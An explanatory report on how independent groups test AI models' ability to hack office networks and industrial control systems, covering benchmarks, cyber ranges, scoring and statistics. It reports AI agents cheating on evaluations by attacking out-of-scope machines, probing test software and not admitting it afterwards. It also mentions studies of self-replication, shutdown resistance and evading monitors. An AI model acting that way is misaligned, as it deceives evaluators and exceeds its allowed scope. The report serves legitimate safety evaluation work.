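# Independent tests of whether AI models can hack infrastructure: who runs them, what they need and who pays

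## What these tests are and who runs them

A cyber-offence capability evaluation measures how well an AI model can attack computer systems, alone or with a human. Nonprofits, government institutes, university groups and specialist companies run these tests, and so do the models' developers. The targets are mostly practice machines and simulated networks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran one of these tests in spring 2026. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced that April, access to the network and the goal of taking it over without human help. The full attack takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours.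 Each attempt ended when the model succeeded or had used 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The institute reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten, so a score for one version may not hold for a later version with the same name.

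The network was an easy target because it had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. The institute cannot say whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

### How a test works

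A model such as Claude Mythos Preview takes in and produces text, so it cannot operate a computer by itself. Testers therefore connect it to a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools over many steps. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of its tools, typically a command line on the computer used for the attack. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it and sends back the output. This can repeat until the budget runs out.

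A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the usual rule of thumb is that one token equals three-quarters of an English word. At that rate, 100 million tokens is about 75 million words, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. The labs (the companies that develop the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) charge by the token, so the token budget is the main measure of what an attempt costs to run.

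Scaffold and token budget both affect the score. On SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering tasks, the UK institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers raised average success by almost 40% over a minimal one, though its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the gap has recently shown signs of closing. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress when they hit the 100-million-token limit. Testers use the word elicitation for the prompting, tooling and tuning that bring out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation produces a low score that looks exactly like a weak model's, so a failure is much weaker evidence about a model's ability than a success, which proves that the model can do the task.

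Most targets are either puzzles or simulated networks. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a security puzzle with a hidden text string, the flag, in a place that only a successful intruder could read, such as a protected file on a badly configured server. The model passes if it submits the right string. Human hackers have competed at these puzzles for decades, so testers have many to choose from, and a computer can mark the answers. But each puzzle tests only one or two skills in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, built for attack exercises, where the model has to chain many steps together and use what it learned on one machine to attack the next. The same model can get quite different results on the two. In one round of tests, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the AI Security Institute's expert-level puzzles and finished the range three times out of ten. Ranges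 are also scarce. In spring 2026 the institute had two, too few to draw a trend from, so it used its much larger stock of short tasks to measure trends.

Some tests involve human participants. In a human uplift study, volunteers attempt attack exercises with or without access to an AI model, and the uplift is the difference in their results. Other studies time professionals on the tasks so that testers can express a model's score in hours of skilled work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

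Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that automatically block them. These safeguards interfere with capability tests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report that half of their volunteers with AI access ran into refusals, and that 40 per cent of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. A lab can switch the safeguards off for its own staff or for an outsider it trusts, but other testers have to work with the safeguards on or find a way around them.

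### What infrastructure means here

"Infrastructure" here covers two kinds of system. One is the office network, whose servers hold a company's email, files and accounts; The Last Ones imitates one of these. The other is the industrial control system (ICS), or operational technology (OT), which consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes. In a waterworks, power grid or factory, small dedicated computers read sensors and open valves, start pumps or trip circuit breakers, while operators follow the process on screens. An intruder in the office network can steal data or lock it up, while one who reaches the controllers can cut off water or power, or wreck machinery.

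Office systems and operational technology are often connected, and an attacker may well enter through the office side, so test results need careful reading. The UK AI Security Institute's second range, Cooling Tower, centres on operational technology, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing sections. The institute points out that the model's failure to finish therefore did not show that it was bad at attacking control systems. The newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts.

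### The nonprofits

An independent evaluator is a tester that neither develops the model nor belongs to the company that does. What it can learn depends heavily on which models it can access. Anyone can test a released model, meaning one the public can use through a product, a paid interface or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A pre-release test covers a version the public cannot yet use, and outsiders can run one only if the lab gives them access.

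Five nonprofits do much of the work that follows, and they differ enormously in size and in how much they care about hacking.

Palisade Research, a registered charity in Berkeley, California, comes closest to specialising in these tests. An early hiring notice lists a team of three, one of them part-time. A later team page lists 18 people, including the executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, who earlier helped build Anthropic's information security programme. The group's oldest listed publication dates from October 2023. Since then, its staff have entered AI models in hacking competitions against human teams, tested OpenAI's o3 on a simulated corporate network of three connected machines, and set up decoy servers in ten countries to catch real AI-driven attacks. They work mostly with models that anyone can buy or download. For example, their study of self-replicating models, which Euronews'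 *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) covered in May, used OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus series.

In *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal from December 2025, Palisade's staff explain that they study cybersecurity because it lets them measure AI agents against live opposition and track improvement over time. They worry that people may lose control of such agents. Much of the appeal concerns public and policy work. Palisade keeps a full-time presence in Washington, briefs members of Congress and officials, advises public speakers on AI risk and makes videos. It launched a YouTube channel in February 2026. Palisade is open about using its test results to support its case. This is a reason to examine its published methods more closely, but not to discount its findings.

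METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") started as ARC Evals, inside another nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, and announced its new name and independence in December 2023. It now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy people. It mainly measures general autonomy, or how much an agent can do on a computer without help, from small code edits up to AI research. Its staff want to find out whether the labs are on track to lose control of their systems. More recently they have also studied whether agents might act in ways that nobody intended and whether anyone would catch them. Hacking is one of many parts of this work. METR's description of itself used to list finding new security flaws among the things that AI might do one day, but the staff removed it because AI systems can now do it.

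METR's main contribution to cyber testing is the time-horizon measure, which its researchers developed on software tasks and which the UK institute and Lyptus Research have since applied to attacks. METR also has better access than most nonprofits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to models and free tokens, though it takes no money from AI companies.

Lyptus Research in Sydney is the youngest and smallest of the five. It grew out of two small grants to its founder, Sean Peters, a software engineer and team lead with twelve years' experience, and it describes itself as not-for-profit in *What this grant produced*. According to *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, a funding request from spring 2026, the group was growing to three people and planned to register as a charity. Its first major study came out in April 2026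 and compared models with ten professional security practitioners on attack tasks. The models included Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus Research has put a dataset from the work online. Peters writes that building cyber tasks takes deeper attack expertise than the group has, and that studies with human experts suit it better. The group also does research on reading what goes on inside models, which is unrelated to hacking.

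RAND is a nonprofit that has done research for policymakers since 1948, on health care and education as well as national security. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does The RAND have?* estimates that it had about 2,087 staff in June 2026. Testing AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is a small part of its work. The UK institute commissioned RAND's uplift study by Aguirre and colleagues, which had 157 participants. Governments often commission research this way to get staff and experience they would otherwise have to assemble themselves. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available coding agent, with hardly any human involvement. Reusing the tasks let RAND compare the agent's results with those of people who had worked with the previous year's chatbots.

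MITRE is the largest of the five. It began in 1958 as a not-for-profit adviser to the US government on systems engineering. According to MITRE's *Corporate Profile* (2026), it operates six of the 42 federally funded research and development centres, which the US government pays for and outside organisations run. An undated MITRE description gives it about 10,000 employees. Its project for testing models, OCCULT (Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing), started in spring 2024 and drew on a decade of in-house work on automated attacks. Two of the engineers, Marissa Dotter and Gianpaolo Russo, described it in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, an interview from the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. OCCULT places the model in a simulation that imitates a real network down to the command-line output, and classifies the model's actions by the techniques that real attackers use.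 The team also records how visible the activity would be to a defender, which is useful because the UK institute's range does not take points off for conspicuous activity.

Other nonprofits do related work but don't run these attack tests. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, compiled the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Redwood Research studies how to control untrusted models, and Lyptus has considered sharing records of human attacks with it.

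### Governments, universities, companies and labs

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 systems, covering chemistry and biology as well as hacking. It is the best placed of the outside testers described here because labs give it access to models before release, it can build its own cyber ranges, and it also tests safeguards. It has found a weakness in the safeguards of every system it has tried. It withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is a reasonable precaution but means outsiders can't repeat that part of the work. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI also tests unreleased models by agreement with labs, and it has examined released Chinese models.

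University groups at Berkeley, Stanford, Illinois, New York University and Maryland contribute mainly by building and publishing collections of tasks. A nonprofit with three staff can then run a test that it could not have written itself. In late 2025, Stanford researchers and the security company Gray Swan also tested AI agents and professional human testers on a real organisation's network. Lyptus Research would like to do the same with consenting businesses.

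Some companies test models for a fee. Irregular tests unreleased models for labs, which publish the findings in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations under contract, and Booz Allen is a large consultancy whose main client is the US government. These companies are independent in the sense that they don't make the models they test, even when the model's developer is their customer.

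The labs have their own testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* stress-tests the company's models to find the limits of what they can do (a red team is a group that plays the attacker). Such a team sees a model months before any outsider and can run it without safeguards, but it is also judging its employer's product.

| Tester | Legal form | What it tests | Whose models it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
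| Palisade Research | US charity | Hacking competitions, simulated networks, self-replication, resistance to shutdown | Released models |
| METR | US nonprofit | General autonomy, mainly on software tasks; whether monitoring would catch an agent | Released models, and access granted by five large AI companies |
| Lyptus Research | Australian not-for-profit; planned charity registration in 2026 | Attack tasks, with professionals as the yardstick | Released models |
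| RAND | US nonprofit | CTF tasks, by volunteers with AI and by agents alone | Released models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| MITRE | US not-for-profit company | Attack techniques in simulated networks | Released models |
| University groups | Public and private universities | Published task collections; some trials against professionals | Mostly released models |
| AI Security Institute | UK government body | CTF tasks, two cyber ranges, safeguards | Pre-release and released models from several labs |
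| US CAISI | US government centre within NIST | Cyber and other security-related capabilities | Pre-release models by agreement; released models |
| Irregular, EquiStamp, Booz Allen | For-profit companies | Whatever the client orders | Models that the client supplies; released models |
| Labs | Companies | Their own models, before and after release | Their own, with or without safeguards |

Control systems are nearly absent from the third column. Palisade, METR and Lyptus do not mention them when describing their work. RAND's challenges dealt with networks, operating systems and software flaws, and the MITRE engineers described simulated computer networks. Cooling Tower, the only range here that includes operational technology, belongs to a government. Several nonprofits can therefore offer evidence on whether a model can break into an office network, but on these accounts hardly any can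 yet do so for the control systems of a pumping station.

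## Building the tasks and scoring the runs

An evaluator first has to decide what the model will attack. The usual targets are capture-the-flag puzzles, real programs with known flaws, and simulated networks. Puzzles take little work to build. A good simulated network is more realistic but can take months, so a nonprofit with three staff has to decide how much realism is worth the extra work.

The nonprofit MITRE offers one way to choose tasks in its OCCULT framework. MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods real intruders use, sorted by purpose, such as stealing passwords or moving from one computer to another. Under OCCULT, designers record which parts of the catalogue a test covers, whether the model advises a human attacker, works alongside one or attacks alone, and what kind of reasoning the task requires. Comparing a test with the catalogue makes gaps easy to see,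 even when the test has many tasks. A collection of 100 puzzles about web pages, for example, might have no task that involves moving from one computer to another.

### Puzzles

Andy Zhang, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford built Cybench from 40 puzzles used in existing hacking competitions. A model passes a task if it submits the correct flag. In December 2024, US AISI (2024), now CAISI, used Cybench to test OpenAI's o1 and reviewed the transcripts as well as the scores. Models have since improved so much that results from that period are only of historical interest.

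The UK AI Security Institute has its own collection of 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. The top tier is for experts, by which the institute typically means people with at least ten years' experience. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The Decoder notes that the gap between the top two is within the margin of error. The institute had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on its expert tasks, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

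Puzzles leave out most of what makes an intrusion hard. The player knows that a solution exists and roughly where to look for it. On a real network, most machines have no weakness worth attacking, and an intruder can spend hours checking them.

### Flaws in real software

Security researchers publish many of the flaws they find in real programs, and each gets a number in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). CVE-Bench, by Yuxuan Zhu, Antony Kellermann and colleagues, tests whether an agent can attack web applications with severe flaws from this list. Real applications have no flag to find, so the builders defined a set of harmful outcomes and put a program inside each target to check whether the agent had caused one.

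*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in this method. Suppose an application has two pages through which an attacker could read the database. The marking program detects that the agent has read the database but not which page it used, so it may credit the wrong flaw. Liu and colleagues kept the outcome check and also compared the web address in the agent's attack with the one in their reference solution.

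CyberGym, built by Zhun Wang, Tianneng Shi and colleagues at Berkeley, is much larger, with 1,507 flaws. The agent gets a description of a known flaw and the program's source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. CyberGym then runs that input on both the faulty and the repaired versions of the program, and the agent passes if only the faulty one misbehaves. A collection of this size is possible because open-source projects keep both versions.

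But an input that triggers a flaw and crashes a program may be no use to an intruder, who needs to take control of the computer or steal something from it. ExploitGym, a 2026 project with Wang again as first author, tests whether models can turn flaws into working attacks, which is harder. Even a working attack on one program is only part of an intrusion, because the intruder must first find the program and then use the access gained.

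### An open set of ranges

AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues at Fudan University released in June 2026, is the most useful of these collections for a small evaluator that wants to test whole attacks. Both the targets and the software for running the tests are public. Six security specialists, each with more than five years' experience, helped build it.

Half of the benchmark tests whether a model can break in. It contains 110 flaws in 15 web applications, including the blogging software WordPress. Of these, 56 were already public and 36 are artificial flaws planted by the builders. The other 18 were zero-days, flaws that nobody had made public, and the builders reported them to the software's developers before using them. The other half of the benchmark tests whether a model can spread through a network after getting in. It has eight ranges with a total of 156 machines, 113 of which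 are decoys.

To make the attack harder, some machines also restart during the test, so an agent loses its access unless it has prepared a way back in. Others run antivirus software, and in some ranges a simulated defender reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scanning. The scoring software checks for marker files that the agent leaves on each machine it takes over. A marker in the administrator's own folder proves full control, while one in an ordinary folder proves only limited access.

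Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and agent software three times each. The scores below are from runs with no hints beyond a starting address.

| Model (agent software) | Web flaws, average of three runs | Web flaws, any of three runs | Network targets, average of three runs | Network targets, any of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
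| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max (Qwen Code) | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Claude Code) | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 (Claude Code) | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 (Kimi Code) | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network figures are the share of available targets that the agents won, so they don't mean that GPT-5.5 gained full control of a third of the networks. All six models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the table is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

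On the web applications, agents mostly failed because they never found the faulty page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. When the researchers told agents which pages had flaws, scores rose by up to 21.8 percentage points. With the fullest hints, GPT-5.5 scored 33.0% on web flaws and 46.3% on network targets.

On the networks, agents wasted much of their effort on machines with no weakness. In one case they took over a company's internal wiki but didn't search it systematically for the passwords and information that led to the next system. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points), failed on the same task, so better attack software alone may not fix the problem.

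The benchmark leaves out tricking employees, attacking cloud accounts and tampering with software suppliers. It also leaves out attacks on Windows domains, the shared systems of accounts and permissions that many companies use to run their office networks.

### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The UK institute's ranges are the most demanding published designs, although outsiders can't download them. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four separate sections, according to AISI. The agent starts with access to the network but no passwords. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the final objective as extracting sensitive data from a protected internal database, and groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. Mythos Preview completed the attack in spring 2026.

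In its March 2026 paper on its ranges, the institute estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the attack. In its reports since April, it has given an estimate of 20 hours for the same 32 steps, without explaining the change. Since both figures are estimates, it's safest to treat the attack as 14 to 20 hours of expert work and avoid precise comparisons based on either number.

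The model scores have also changed. GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten attempts according to an early report, but in three of ten according to a later post by the AI Security Institute. The institute did not say in the post whether it had run more attempts or rescored the old ones.

In December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. It took five months to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

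Zero Energy has three separately managed groups of Windows systems, for its offices, its administrators and its research. Machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and security software looks for malicious activity. The agent starts outside the Windows systems with common attack tools and no password. To succeed, it has to obtain the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which gives it control of those systems.

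The biggest difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that Zero Energy's builders set up the defences and knew of no route past them. The builders of The Last Ones planted a sequence of flaws for the agent to find.

Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the results by model:

- GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.
- GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short.
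- GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, didn't succeed in any attempt.

The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. Both models formed theories about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and wrote or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

Several things made the task easier than a real attack. The most important, I think a defender would agree, is that nobody was watching.

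The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. A good security team would have a long time to notice a 15-hour attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, which matters because the agent's goal was a password. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

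An error in the range's router let the agents pass off their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. The error doesn't account for the whole result, because it was in the range itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. The institute plans to correct the error and test agents from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

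Other differences could make Zero Energy easier or harder to hack than a real network. It is small and has no cloud services, which most companies now rely on, but it also has no careless employees or forgotten old machines. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

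### What counts as success

The simplest scoring rule is to count only complete attacks, but this doesn't show how far a model got before it failed. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, yet it averaged 16 of the 32 steps, against 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. Under this rule, Opus 4.6 would score the same as a model that couldn't get past the first machine.

Counting steps solves that problem but creates a smaller one, because steps differ in difficulty. A model that completes half of them hasn't necessarily done half the work. The builders also have to know the route to count its steps. At Zero Energy they didn't, so there is little to score except the final goal.

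Evaluators must also decide how to combine repeated runs. GPT-5.5 found 31 of AgentCyberRange's web flaws across three runs, but only 17 of those appeared in more than one run. Its score is 16.1% if the evaluator averages the runs and 28.2% if a flaw counts when any run finds it. The average shows what to expect from one attempt, while the higher figure better reflects an attacker who can keep trying. For example, a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Evaluators can use either figure if they say which it is and use the same one for every model.

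Testers also need a rule for scoring refusals. In the network tests, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 12 trials for safety reasons, and Liu and colleagues left these out of its score. Excluding them makes sense for measuring capability, but a test of how much help a criminal would get from the public version should count them as failures.

A test's time limit can determine whether a model succeeds. AgentCyberRange stops each task after two hours. The fastest successful run at Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so both Astra models would have scored zero there under a two-hour limit.

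### What ten runs can show

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and its newer version finished it in six of ten. Ten attempts per version are too few to be sure that the underlying success rate doubled.

A confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of runs. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the 95% interval is:

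(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For three successes in ten, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10. The top line comes to 0.492 ± 0.343 and the bottom to 1.384, which gives an interval of about 11% to 60%. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Range and model | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
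| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap between 31% and 60%, but that doesn't prove the versions are equally good. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, compares them directly. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would split nine successes in twenty runs at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, and its success on the institute's other range supports this, but twenty runs are too few to establish it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 runs of each model.

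Few evaluators can afford that many long runs of every model. One way to save money is to repeat some tests more than others. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

Repeated runs on one network measure performance only on that network. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are strong evidence that it can beat Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence that it can beat hardened networks in general. The AgentCyberRange results varied widely by target, with the best agents taking over nearly everything in some ranges and getting no further than the entry point in others. An evaluator with a fixed budget will often learn more from a second network than from ten more runs on the first.

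### Checking for cheating

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model solved the task as intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Agents have searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't part of the test and probed the testing software for the answer. Every model AISI checked for this behaviour tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted it to.

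The Decoder reports attempts in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs, 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 11.4% of GPT-5.5's, 9.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 7.8% of Mythos Preview's. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of about 11% to 18%, far narrower than ten runs could give. Many of these attempts may have failed. The true rates could also be higher, because the institute searched the logs with another AI model, which may have missed some cases.

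Models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked afterwards, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. The institute's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and say that to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated their published scores. This takes time, but a small evaluator can't safely skip it, because one undetected shortcut in ten runs would turn two genuine successes into a reported three.

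Evaluators can also find broken tasks by reading transcripts. One of the institute's puzzles was impossible to solve because of a setup error. An evaluator who hadn't read the transcript would have recorded the failure as a weakness in the model.

### Leaked answers and outgrown tests

Models learn from public text that may include the solutions to a test, a problem evaluators call contamination. Competition puzzles are especially exposed because players often publish their solutions. A model that has read a solution may get the flag from memory, and its transcript can look like the work of a very good hacker.

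Irregular, which tests models for labs, tries to avoid this by keeping its tasks private. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company's staff study real incidents, map the choices the attackers faced and build new networks around those choices. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't repeat the results or check whether the tasks are fair. Anyone can inspect and run AgentCyberRange, but developers may train future models on it, deliberately or not.

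Testing models on flaws that nobody has found yet avoids this problem, since no answer exists to leak. While testing GPT-5.5 on AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues saw it discover a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote a working attack for it. Such discoveries are convincing evidence of skill, but they are hard to use as a benchmark because nobody knows the total number of flaws to score against, and experts have to confirm each discovery by hand.

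Even a test with no leaks stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. This is called saturation, and it now happens quickly. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in the UK institute's collection of short tests, each at least eight hours of expert work. ExploitBench, a public test of attack-writing, appeared in May 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, according to a second-hand account in Mathrubhumi (2026). David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 it considered those benchmarks "useless". Slater sells AI-driven security testing, so he has a reason to say this, but the institute's results support the general point.

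A saturated test can't rank the strongest models or show how much further they could go, but a nonprofit can still use it to see when a cheaper model, or one that anyone can download, reaches a level that only the leading models had reached before. The NCSC's Haigh expects downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. An evaluator could check that forecast by running the old tasks on each new release, without building another range.

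## Testing attacks on industrial control systems

The puzzles and ranges described so far mostly imitate office computers and web servers. Tests of attacks on waterworks, power grids and factories are newer and less common, and the six described here all appeared in 2026. Some testers had models write attack plans, some built simulations, and some used real controllers. More realistic targets make a test harder to repeat and more likely to break something.

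### How control systems differ as targets

Small computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run industrial plants. Each one continuously reads its sensors, works out what to do and sends out commands. This cycle can undo an attack, because the control program may overwrite a value in the controller's memory moments after an intruder changes it.

Controllers communicate through specialised protocols (rules for exchanging messages) that vary by manufacturer and industry. For example, a pump command can be a named item on one controller and a numbered memory location on another (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *PLCBench*). Models also get less feedback when they make mistakes. A web server usually answers a bad request with an error message, while an industrial device may return unfamiliar binary data or nothing. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) found that some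 models then got stuck in loops.

Old equipment can make an attack easier. Water and electricity companies in North America rely heavily on a protocol called DNP3. One version of it checks who sent each command, but Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* reports that most utilities still run DNP3 without this check. An intruder who can reach a device that lacks the check may be able to send it commands without having to break into it.

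But sending a command is much easier than knowing which command will do harm. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky listed for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery. In one, an intruder wrecked the compressors of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. The attacker had to understand refrigeration to do that. Another attacker wrote malware aimed at Israeli water plants and finished the part that spreads on USB sticks, but not the part meant to interfere with the water. A test that ends when the model gets into a controller therefore leaves out the stage where most human attackers have failed.

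According to Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026), industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. This rules out most testing on working plants, and copies are expensive. An evaluator can duplicate a simulated office network many times and reset it after every run, but must buy each real controller and can use it for only one run at a time, and the attack may destroy it.

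### Planning an attack on paper

The cheapest way to run these tests is without a plant. In October 2026 the security company Frenos reported on ten AI models that had planned attacks on industrial systems, including the software that supervises water treatment. Frenos told the models about the target, the access the attacker already had, the available actions and the goal, so they didn't have to find a target or get into it. Each model had to arrange the actions into a plan, and the researchers used a simulation to check whether the plan would reach the goal.

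Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides the study's 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. Most of the tests were single decisions, so the claims about complete plans rest on a much smaller number.

Press reports differ on the results. Most say that the three best models produced working plans in about 90% of attempts. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* adds that the three most advanced models had "full success" rates of 17.9% to 31.9%. The lower rates probably belong to different models, rather than to the same models judged by a stricter standard. Frenos tested six frontier models, meaning the most advanced commercial ones, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche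 e idriche* lists the models' scores separately and shows that three of the frontier models did far better than the other three.

| Models tested by Frenos | Share of attack plans that worked |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

According to Key4biz, Frenos also distinguishes between coverage (the share of attack routes that a model found at least once) and consistency (the share of attempts that succeeded). The figures in the table appear to measure consistency, so a model with a low score may still have found many of the routes at least once.

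A gap of almost 60 percentage points between frontier models is surprising. Refusals could explain part of it. Frenos hasn't named the models, so outsiders can't rerun the test to find out. Some models also left out necessary steps or relied on access they didn't have.

Frenos has a commercial interest in the result. Its product, according to the product directory CyberSecTools, simulates attacks on a digital copy of a customer's control network, which is close to what the models did in the study. Even if the figures are accurate, they show only that the best models can put the pieces of an attack in a workable order once somebody has collected the pieces.

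### Simulated systems

CritBench tests whether models can do some of that collecting. Keppler and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany built its 81 tasks around electrical substations, where power lines meet and the voltage changes. Modern substations have networked relays that cut the power when they detect a fault. In 30 tasks, the model reads configuration files to work out how a substation is set up. Another 30 use recordings of network traffic. In the remaining 21, the model works on a live simulated device, where it might have to open a circuit breaker or change a protection setting. A separate program reports the device's state afterwards, so a model can't pass these tasks just by claiming to have done them.

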